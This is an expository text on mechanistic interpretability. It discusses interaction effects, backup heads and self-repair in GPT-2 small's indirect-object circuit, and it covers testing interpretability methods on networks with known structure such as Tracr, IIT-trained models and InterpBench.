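The best place to study interactions is a circuit whose parts researchers have already tested in groups. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads as the circuit for identifying indirect objects and sorted them into seven groups. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

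| Group | Heads | Role in "When Mary and John … John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and record its position |
| Induction | 4 | Use what the previous token heads copied to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
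| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names and make them less likely |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy "Mary" after the name movers fail |

Wang and colleagues found the last group by accident. They had traced the circuit backwards from the output, and to check for copies they had missed, they removed all three name movers at once, replacing their activations with averages over prompts with unrelated names. The lead of "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%. They then looked for heads that directly affected the output in the damaged network and called the eight with the largest effects "backups". Before the removal, only four of these resembled name movers. Two others attended equally to both names, one favoured "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

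The discovery led them to a test they call completeness. If any subset of the circuit's heads is removed from both the circuit and the whole network, the two should still behave alike. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so they could test only a sample. They found no serious mismatch when they removed random subsets or whole groups of heads. They also ran a greedy search, which builds a subset by adding heads that make the mismatch worse. It found subsets on which the circuit and the network differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the network's normal lead of 3.56. Those subsets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

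### What noising does to the name movers

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for every head on 1,000 pairs of prompts. The table gives the results for six heads from five of the groups, in units of Mary's lead.

| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
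| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 has the largest PIE of any head. Inserting its clean value alone into a run that otherwise contains only unrelated names raises Mary's lead by 2.6. In the clean run, corrupting it lowers the lead by only 0.3, which ranks it twelfth by NIE. Corrupting L9H6 even makes the network do better. L9H6 ranks second by PIE but third from last by NIE, just above the two negative name movers. A researcher who relied on noising would therefore conclude that L9H6, which copies the right answer, is one of the three most harmful heads in the network.

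PIE has the opposite weakness. Restoring L5H5 to its clean value in the corrupted run has almost no effect, because the heads that would normally use its output are still processing a prompt with no repeated name. All nine previous token, duplicate token and induction heads rank in the top 26 by NIE, but only L5H5 does by PIE.

The average interactions follow the groups fairly well, with negative values for name movers and positive ones for the heads that detect repetition and steer attention. However, for 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the PIE across prompt pairs is larger than its mean.

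### Pairs and groups of components

INT compares a component with everything else at once. To find out which other components matter, one has to change two together. If $E(A, B)$ is the loss from noising A and B jointly, their cross-interaction is

$$\text{xINT}(A, B) = E(A, B) - \text{NIE}(A) - \text{NIE}(B).$$

For a larger set, the joint loss is the sum of the individual NIEs plus a cross-interaction for every pair, every triple and so on up to the whole set. A researcher therefore can't use scores for single components alone to predict what removing a group will do.

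Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an example from a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose a number above 32. Ablating the layer 1 MLP reduces performance by 0.374, ablating the layer 2 MLP reduces it by 0.517, and ablating both reduces it by 1.107. The combined drop exceeds the sum of the separate drops by 0.216, the cross-interaction, so each MLP matters more when the other is ablated.

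The cross-interaction is easy to misread because its sign in the gate example is the opposite of INT's. Noising both inputs of the OR gate lowers its output by 1 and noising either one alone lowers it by 0, so the cross-interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1, while INT was −1. For the AND gate it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, while INT was +1. The signs differ because INT is A's effect with B intact minus its effect with B corrupted, and the cross-interaction reverses that subtraction. In a real network "the rest" contains far more than B, so neither number can be calculated from the other.

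A cross-interaction can arise even in a linear network. Suppose A passes a signal to B, which passes it to the output unchanged. Noising A, B or both lowers the score by 1, so the cross-interaction is −1, although INT is zero for both components. A negative value may therefore mean that two signals have to arrive together or that one component feeds the other. Heimersheim and Nanda classify both cases as AND.

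The second reading fits the heads that detect the repeated name and the S-inhibition heads that receive their signal. All 36 pairs between these groups have negative cross-interactions, and the strongest is −0.503, between L5H5 and L8H6. The eight pairs between S-inhibition heads and negative name movers all have positive cross-interactions. For example, L10H7 normally lowers Mary's lead by 1.25, but by only 0.62 when L8H6 is corrupted. This smaller harmful effect counts as a positive change, so the positive values do not mean that the two groups duplicate each other.

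Corrupting the circuit's 26 heads together reduces Mary's lead over John by 4.75, more than the 3.68 reduction from corrupting all 144 heads. Corrupting the other 118 while the circuit is intact reduces the lead by 1.44, so their cross-interaction with the circuit is about −2.5. Only attention heads carry information from one position to another, so corrupting all of them leaves the last token with no information about Mary or John, and neither name should lead on average. If so, corrupting only the circuit leaves the remaining heads favouring John by about 1.1.

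This complicates the common practice of scoring a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much performance survives. The heads outside this circuit help when it is working but do harm when it isn't, and a score taken with the circuit intact doesn't measure that harm.

### Which backup heads are backups

If a head backs up the name movers, its effect should grow once they are removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked this by measuring each backup head's cross-interaction with the three name movers together. Adding that to the head's NIE gives its effect after the name movers are removed.

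| Head | Resembles a name mover? | Effect with name movers intact | Effect without them | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L11H2 | No | −0.359 | 0.237 | +0.596 |
| L10H2 | No | 0.052 | 0.312 | +0.260 |
| L10H6 | Yes | 0.177 | 0.274 | +0.097 |
| L11H9 | No | 0.045 | 0.111 | +0.066 |
| L9H7 | No | 0.336 | 0.364 | +0.028 |
| L10H1 | Yes | 0.110 | 0.127 | +0.017 |
| L9H0 | Yes | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
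| L10H10 | Yes | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |

Three of the four heads that resemble name movers hardly change, so by this measure they are not backups. Their INT is negative, as it would be for one input of an OR gate, but any overlap is with components other than the three name movers. L11H2 changes the most, and it works against the right answer in the intact network.

Part of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues comes from differences in measurement. Wang and colleagues chose heads by the size of their direct effect on the output after the removal, but a head's effect can be large then without having increased. They also replaced activations with averages, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues took replacement activations from single prompts and counted effects that pass through later heads.

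The removal also changes the effect of the negative name mover L10H7, from −1.25 to +0.27. This change of about 1.5 is larger than the changes of all eight backup heads combined. Much of the network's resilience on this task may therefore come from a head that stops suppressing the answer rather than from backup heads that start producing it.

### Self-repair

In self-repair, later components compensate for an ablated one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating one attention layer led another to compensate, even in language models trained without dropout. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout was the cause, since training with it favors redundant components.

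Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair after ablating individual attention heads on ordinary text. They define a head's direct effect as what it adds to the correct token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability), excluding any effect through later components. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, across several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. Ablating the same head could produce no self-repair on one token and, on another, so much that the prediction improved.

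Some of the repair happens without any other component taking over. Before the output, the network divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so dividing by its size leaves the remaining contributions larger than before. If the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head scales up the remaining contributions by 2%, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm restores roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as only a rough guide.

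They also found neurons that partly erase what earlier heads write. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron reads this and subtracts 0.7. The net contribution is 0.3, so ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, and the apparent self-repair is 0.7. Yet the neuron is following the same rule as before the ablation, subtracting 70% of whatever the head adds. If the neuron responds linearly, INT is zero for both components and their cross-interaction is 0.7.

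Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most self-repair is of this kind. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the effect on the answer. Instead of ablating these core neurons, they moved them in steps between their value on a true statement and their value on its false counterpart. With $\lambda = 1$ for the normal value, $\lambda = -1$ for the opposite one and 0 for the midpoint, the contribution of a later component $r$ was close to a straight line,

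$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, $r$ is a counterweight. It opposes the core neurons when they work normally and opposes them less as their signal fades. The contribution of a component that switches on only after a failure would instead stay flat and then rise. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to the contributions at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the contributions at two values in between fairly well.

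The proportion of counterweights means little, because Ahmad and colleagues picked components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. The straight lines are better evidence, though five points are too few to rule out other smooth curves. In GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect objects, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. This agrees with the behaviour of L10H7 but doesn't show that true backups are absent, since three heads didn't fit and the main experiment covered only one task.

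### Interactions without every subset

Testing all subsets is impossible for most circuits, and even the pairs among GPT-2 small's 144 heads number 10,296. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) reduce the work by asking only which other components become more important when an already identified set $S$, such as the three name movers, is removed.

Let $e(u)$ be the change in the network's logits from ablating $u$ in the intact network, and $e(u \mid S)$ the change from ablating it after removing $S$. If $I(T)$ is the interaction among all the components in $T$, defined as the cross-interaction was but for the whole vector of logits, then

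$$e(u \mid S) - e(u) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subseteq S} I(R \cup \{u\}).$$

For a set of two components, $s$ and $t$, the right-hand side is $I(u,s) + I(u,t) + I(u,s,t)$. One subtraction gives this total, so the terms don't have to be measured separately. With three components in $S$ there are seven terms, so this saves only a modest amount of work, but with twenty there are more than a million. The method requires two ablated runs for each candidate plus two shared ones, or 284 runs per prompt for the 141 heads that aren't name movers.

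Gong and colleagues rank the candidates by how much the size of the effect grows,

$$\|e(u \mid S)\|^2 - \|e(u)\|^2,$$

where the measure of size gives more weight to tokens that the intact network considers likely. A randomly chosen head from Wang and colleagues' eight backups outranked a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 60.3% when they ranked heads by ordinary ablation. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure dropped to about 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the network is hurt. Holding LayerNorm fixed raised it to 98.3%, which rules out rescaling as the explanation.

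This can be reconciled with the finding that three of the backups don't respond to the loss of the name movers. A figure of 94.1% still leaves an average of about eight other heads ranked above each backup. Gong and colleagues also count changes to every token's logit, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues count only changes in the gap between two names' logits, so a head that began to raise both names equally would register only in Gong and colleagues' study.

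Gong and colleagues therefore ran a second test that doesn't use the old labels. They removed the name movers while freezing the eight top-ranked heads at their outputs in the intact network, which prevents those heads from compensating. Mary's lead fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they froze the original eight backups and 0.27, with a wide margin of error, when they froze eight random heads. So the top-ranked heads do contribute to the repair, but the test can't distinguish spares from counterweights, because freezing stops either kind from changing.

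The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. The ranking agreed with the measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also returns a sum, so positive and negative interactions can cancel, and it requires a starting set $S$.

*SPEX* (2025) describes a method for when nobody has such a set. The method writes the output as a sum of terms, one for each subset of parts, and assumes that only a few terms are large. A decoding algorithm can then find the large terms from a limited number of experiments. Finding $s$ important interactions of up to $d$ parts among $n$ takes on the order of $s \times d \times n$ operations, apart from slowly growing factors, whereas standard methods need about $n^d$. For 100 important interactions of up to three heads among 144, that is about 43,000 operations instead of 3 million.

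The method was designed for words in a prompt, but its successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), also applies to attention heads. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered history questions, interactions between heads accounted for more of the variation in accuracy in deeper layers, especially interactions within the same layer. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and can't receive each other's output, so their interactions must arise in later components that process their combined output. Some of the interactions may occur because the experiment set heads to zero, which disturbs LayerNorm more than other replacements do.

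### What a single label leaves out

A label such as "name mover" can describe what a component writes or the effect of writing it. Wang and colleagues have good evidence for the label in the first sense. They passed names through the name movers' weights, as if each head attended fully to one name, and the name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, versus less than 20% for an average head. That result doesn't depend on the state of other heads. The effect of L9H9 has no single true value, because it is 2.6 or 0.3 depending on the rest of the network.

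Noising tests necessity, meaning whether the network needs the component when everything else works, and denoising tests sufficiency, meaning whether the component is enough when nothing else works. Each input to an OR gate is sufficient but not necessary, while each input to an AND gate is necessary but not sufficient. A study that reports only one of these results and says that the component "represents" the concept leaves out half of the evidence.

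A component can still represent a concept in these cases. A high-level model that contains an OR gate correctly predicts all four runs in the table. If the network stores a variable in two places, the high-level model must include both copies, and the researcher must swap them together.

Labels that describe a component's relation to others need the most care. Rushing and Nanda observed that the backup heads also move names on ordinary text when nothing is ablated, so "backup" describes how they behave on one kind of sentence. Even on those sentences, the label fits L11H2 poorly, because the head lowers Mary's lead by 0.36 when nothing is corrupted and raises it by 0.24 when the three name movers have corrupted values.

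## Testing the tests on networks with known structure

Nobody knows the true algorithm of a trained language model, so researchers can't directly measure how often a test accepts a false claim or rejects a true one. For example, when two studies disagree about which heads in GPT-2 small are backups, there is no known answer to check them against. Researchers have often compared new methods with circuits that people traced by hand, but in *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) consider this approach laborious and possibly unreliable. Researchers can instead try the methods on networks deliberately designed to implement a known algorithm.

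### Compiling a program into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, present a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. The programs are in RASP, a small language for describing what transformers compute. One of them reports, at each position, what share of the tokens so far are "x". For "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Compilation takes six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph with a node for each operation. Here one node marks whether each token is "x", and another averages the marks up to the current position.
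2. Work out which values each node can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the length of the text are.
3. Translate each node separately. The marking step works on one position at a time, so it becomes an MLP. The averaging step combines positions, so it becomes an attention head.
4. Assign these parts to layers, so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
5. Reserve a separate subspace of the residual stream for each variable, at right angles to all the others.
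6. Fill in the weight matrices.

The finished network has a 14-dimensional residual stream, with 12 dimensions for the input, one for the mark and one for the answer. A method that searches for the variable "this token is x" therefore has one correct direction to find.

The fifth step also makes the search unrealistically easy, since no two variables share a direction. Most of the weights and activations are zero, and the network has no LayerNorm. Lindner and colleagues made some networks more realistic by training a projection that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions. Compression removed unnecessary variables and made less important ones share directions. But Gupta and colleagues point out that components that were entirely zero before compression are still there afterwards.

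### Training a network to match an algorithm

DAS keeps a network's weights fixed and searches for an alignment. Interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced, fixes the alignment and trains the weights:

1. Choose an algorithm and assign each of its variables $V$ to particular neurons.
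2. Draw a base $b$ and a source $s$, and make the same swap in the algorithm and in the network.
3. Adjust the network's weights $\theta$ so that its output moves towards the algorithm's.

The loss is

$$\sum_{(b,s)} \text{Loss}\big(\mathcal{H}_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\; \mathcal{L}^{\theta}_{V \leftarrow s}(b)\big),$$

usually alongside the ordinary loss for right answers. Weights that come before the swap receive two adjustments, one from each run. If the loss reaches zero on all pairs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

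Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$" for inputs of 0 and 1:

$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2,$$

with the answer "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1. It gets all four inputs right. The alignment pairs $h_1$ with $x_1$ and $h_2$ with $x_2$. If $h_1$ comes from the source (1, 0) and $h_2$ from the base (0, 1), the algorithm predicts "true", but the sum is 0.95 and the network answers "false". Each unit was relying on a small contribution from the other input. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, for an IIA of 81.25%. A single training step on one swap was enough to make all 32 succeed.

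In a larger experiment, each input was a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. Some combinations, such as a 1, 2 or 3 in the top right, appeared only in the test grids.

| Training | Test accuracy | Test IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary, plus grids with exchanged quadrants | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| IIT | 93.9% | 94.9% |
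| IIT, with swaps only within the same quadrant | 0.1% | 16.9% |

The last row suggests that most of the gain came from moving activations between quadrants. Those swaps could put the activations for a 1 into the top right, although no training grid had a 1 there. IIT helped less on a navigation task, where accuracy on directions left out of training rose only from 0% to 0.26%, or to 14.7% when the network also learned to predict the variables' values.

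The third experiment used BERT and the natural language inference task from the 2021 tests. With the variable aligned to layer 6 or later, IIT brought both accuracy and IIA close to 100%. A second network, trained on extra sentence pairs that the algorithm had labelled, also reached nearly perfect accuracy, but its IIA was very low. This is good evidence that IIA measures something accuracy doesn't. The second network could still have contained the variable at a location outside the fixed alignment.

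### More realistic networks with known circuits

Ordinary IIT can leave part of the computation outside the intended circuit. Suppose a network computes $3x + 2$ as $a + b + c + 2$, where $a = 3x$, $b = x$ and $c = -x$, and the alignment covers only $a$. Every swap of $a$ gives the predicted output because $b$ and $c$ cancel. Swapping $b$ alone would change the output, but IIT does not include that swap.

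Gupta and colleagues therefore added a strictness loss. To compute it, they swap a component that has no role in the algorithm and penalise any departure from the right answer for the base input. Their benchmark, InterpBench, contains 86 transformers trained this way. For 85, the high-level model is a Tracr network, and for the last it is a simplified version of the circuit for indirect objects. The new networks have up to four attention heads per layer, so that some heads lie outside the circuit. They trained the 16 networks in the main evaluation until every validation swap succeeded, both inside and outside the circuit.

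Components outside the circuit had much smaller effects than under ordinary IIT, and the weights looked more like those of normally trained transformers than Tracr's do. Gupta and colleagues also ablated the components that a circuit-finding method had rejected at various thresholds, in the new networks, compiled networks and normally trained ones. Across thresholds, the accuracy of the new networks followed that of the normal networks more closely than the accuracy of the compiled networks did.

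InterpBench can reveal differences between methods that earlier comparisons couldn't. ACDC, which tries removing connections one at a time, did better than a method that learns a mask over components ($p \approx 0.0004$). The basic form of attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a swap from gradients, did poorly, but a version that averages gradients over several points was competitive with ACDC.

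These networks are less useful for judging IIA itself. Their circuits count as known because they passed interchange interventions, so a high IIA on the intended alignment is guaranteed. A compiled network doesn't have this problem, since its structure follows from the program. Each InterpBench network also performs only one task, and Gupta and colleagues say this leaves too few features for any to share directions. The training probably removes backup routes too, because a backup that restored the base answer after a swap would increase the loss.

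### Interactions that compiled networks lack

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction effect, the difference between a component's noising and denoising scores, in all 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench repository. The effect was below $10^{-5}$ for every component and every pair of inputs in 99 programs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where swapping a component changed the output.

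The separate subspaces explain why. An interaction can arise only if a later operation reads the component together with something else that differs between the two inputs. In the program that counts "x", the averaging step reads the marks and the positions, but the positions are the same for every text of a given length.

In Tracr's sorting program, one part works out each number's place in the sorted order, and a later attention head uses those places to move the numbers. An example test uses (1, 2) as the clean input and (4, 3) as the corrupted input, and measures the number that ends up first.

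| Places from | Numbers from | First number |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 1 |
| Corrupted | Clean | 2 |
| Clean | Corrupted | 4 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | 3 |

For the part that computes places, noising gives 1 − 2 = −1 and denoising gives 4 − 3 = 1, so the interaction effect is −2. A method that used only one of these scores would get the sign of the other wrong. It would lose no information on the 99 programs, so methods that ignore interactions look better there than they would in GPT-2 small, where some interactions are large.

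Training a more realistic network to match the program may not solve this. If the trained network gives the same numerical outputs as the compiled one in the two normal runs and the two interchanges, it has the same interaction effect. A network that only produces the same answers could still differ in its confidence.

Researchers can also build networks whose units interact in known ways. Tomaszewski's *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) used a synthetic network in which some pairs of units duplicate each other and others complement each other. Ablating units one at a time was enough to identify the critical ones. A model that learned from interventions on pairs also recovered the duplicates, but it didn't reliably recover the complementary pairs.

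### Simulated systems

Known answers are also available outside neural networks. For *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) assembled ten systems with accepted high-level descriptions. They include a gas of interacting particles, described by the gas laws; a simulated population of predators and prey, described by equations for their numbers; and a Tracr transformer, described by its program. Another is a computer chip like the one in Jonas and Kording's experiment, described by its logic gates or its instruction set. For each system, Méloux and colleagues wrote the translation between levels by hand and made broken versions of the description.

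They then compared more than thirty metrics. Some measure whether the two levels give the same outputs or respond similarly to changes in the inputs. Others measure whether the high-level variables can be read from the low-level states. The causal metrics, including IIA, compare the effects of interventions, and only these metrics reliably separated correct descriptions from broken ones.

The best metric was a new one, the causal abstraction error (CAE), which is the average distance between the results of the two routes in the definition of abstraction. Each sample involves setting some high-level variables, choosing low-level values that translate into them, running both models and comparing their results. A second version starts from the low-level values. CAE also includes a faithfulness test, which changes variables that the description leaves out and checks that the output stays the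 same.

Six small experiments contain flaws that are hard to see from outputs alone. The table gives the reported results.

| Flaw in the description | IIA | CAE without the faithfulness test | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a resource that affects the prey | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Omits a backup path that is normally silent | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Gives a middle variable the wrong value and corrects for it later | Missed | Found | Found |
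| Adds a cause that has no effect | Found | Found | Found |
| Gives the wrong rule for a value that no input produces | Found | Found | Found |
| Leaves out a real causal link | Missed | Found | Found |

Two of the IIA results are odd. In the last experiment, the system computes $m = 2x + 1$ and then $y = 1.5m + 0.5$, while in the description $y = 3x + 2$ regardless of $m$. With $x = 1$ in the base and $x = 2$ in the source, swapping $m$ gives $y = 8$, but under the description $y$ should be 5. An ordinary interchange should therefore expose the flaw. But it shouldn't be able to expose a wrong rule for a value that never occurs, because the values it swaps in come from real runs. The version of IIA in this comparison probably differs from the one in the language model experiments, so its two successes out of six are a poor guide to how IIA performs there.

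The first two rows do apply to ordinary IIA, which doesn't change anything outside the alignment. But the faithfulness test changes the omitted variables at random, which in a neural network could create the unnatural states and hidden pathways described earlier. In the experiment with the unused value, these random changes sometimes increased the error of the correct description and made the broken one harder to detect. The test made no difference in most of the ten systems, because only the logic circuit and the gene network have omitted variables to change.

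About 30 sampled interventions were usually enough to detect a flaw, but this figure comes from comparing 100 scores for the broken description with 100 for the correct one. A researcher studying a language model has no correct description to compare with. Rare mistakes also take more interventions to find. If a description is wrong in 1% of cases, a researcher needs about 300 random interventions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

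Researchers can use these metrics to score a description and a translation that someone has already proposed, but not to find the right level of description. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived translation could still pass.

### Encouraging modules without choosing an algorithm

Compilation and IIT both require a complete algorithm. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, instead chose tasks with separate parts and tested whether training would separate those parts within the network. Their main task has four inputs and four outputs, and each output is a different random function of one input. A fully connected network can solve it by mixing the inputs and unmixing them later.

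They added noise to each neuron's activation $h$ during training, with variance proportional to $|h|^\alpha$. When $\alpha$ was 0, so all neurons had equally strong noise, the networks stayed mixed. When it was 1 or 2, the weights separated into four modules, one for each input. Mixing increases error under this kind of noise because it relies on large contributions cancelling. If a network adds 5 to an output and subtracts 5 again, and each contribution has 10% noise, the result differs from 0 by about 0.7.

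A penalty on the loss has the same effect without any noise:

$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i,j} (W_{\ell,ij})^2\, (h_{\ell,j})^2,$$

where $W_{\ell,ij}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ in layer $\ell$ to neuron $i$ in the next. Penalising the squared weights alone produced no modules. The activation function matters too, and separation was weaker with tanh or sigmoid than with ReLU. Dropout also produced modules, since the noise it adds grows with a neuron's activation. This may explain why dropout made the image classifiers described earlier more clusterable.

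To test whether the modules follow the task, Qian and colleagues mixed two of the four inputs before applying the functions. The first layer then had three modules, one of which combined the two mixed inputs, and the later layers had four. When they mixed two outputs, the layers had four modules until the last layer, where the mixing took place. In these tasks, the modules match the true parts.

The amount of data needed for this grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Qian and colleagues estimate that it is proportional to $D m^D$ for $D$ inputs, where $m$ is the number of examples needed for one input. With $m = 10$, going from four inputs to eight multiplies the data needed by 20,000. The penalty is therefore unlikely to find modules in a task with many independent parts unless something else narrows the search.

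Given enough data, networks trained with the penalty were more robust to noise than those trained with ordinary weight decay. Qian and colleagues tested generalisation in a different experiment, where they wired the modules in by hand and used only weight decay. The networks learned a bell-shaped function of two inputs from examples where both inputs had the same sign. On inputs with opposite signs, networks with a separate module for each input did almost as well as on the training region, and fully connected networks did much worse. This doesn't show that modules produced by the penalty would generalise equally well.

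Correct wiring doesn't determine what each module computes. Two or three of 20 correctly wired networks learned a different function that fits the training region perfectly but fails outside it. In another experiment, with one-layer modules, the fully connected layers after the modules computed part of what the modules could have computed.

### How far a pass carries over

A failure on a known network is usually more informative than a success. If a method can't find a variable that has its own direction in a network that performs one task, there is little reason to trust it on a language model, unless the method depends on something the small network lacks, such as sparse features. A success shows that the method works under the benchmark's conditions, such as the separate variables and few interactions in Tracr networks.

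A benchmark's error rate also differs from the probability that a particular accepted claim is false. Suppose a test accepts every true hypothesis and 5% of false ones, and a researcher tries 40 hypotheses, one of which is true. On average, about two false hypotheses will also pass, so an accepted hypothesis has only about a one in three chance of being right. Researchers can measure the 5% on networks with known structure, but those networks can't show them how many of the hypotheses they try on a language model are true. The error rate may also exceed 5% when variables share neurons or the alignment map is more flexible.

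Harder networks with known structure would make better tests. Researchers could compile programs that compare or multiply changing variables, or that include two copies of a variable. They could also use IIT to plant an algorithm in a language model that continues to perform its other tasks. A method that found the planted variable in this model, but not in the same model before planting, would have passed a test much closer to its intended use.
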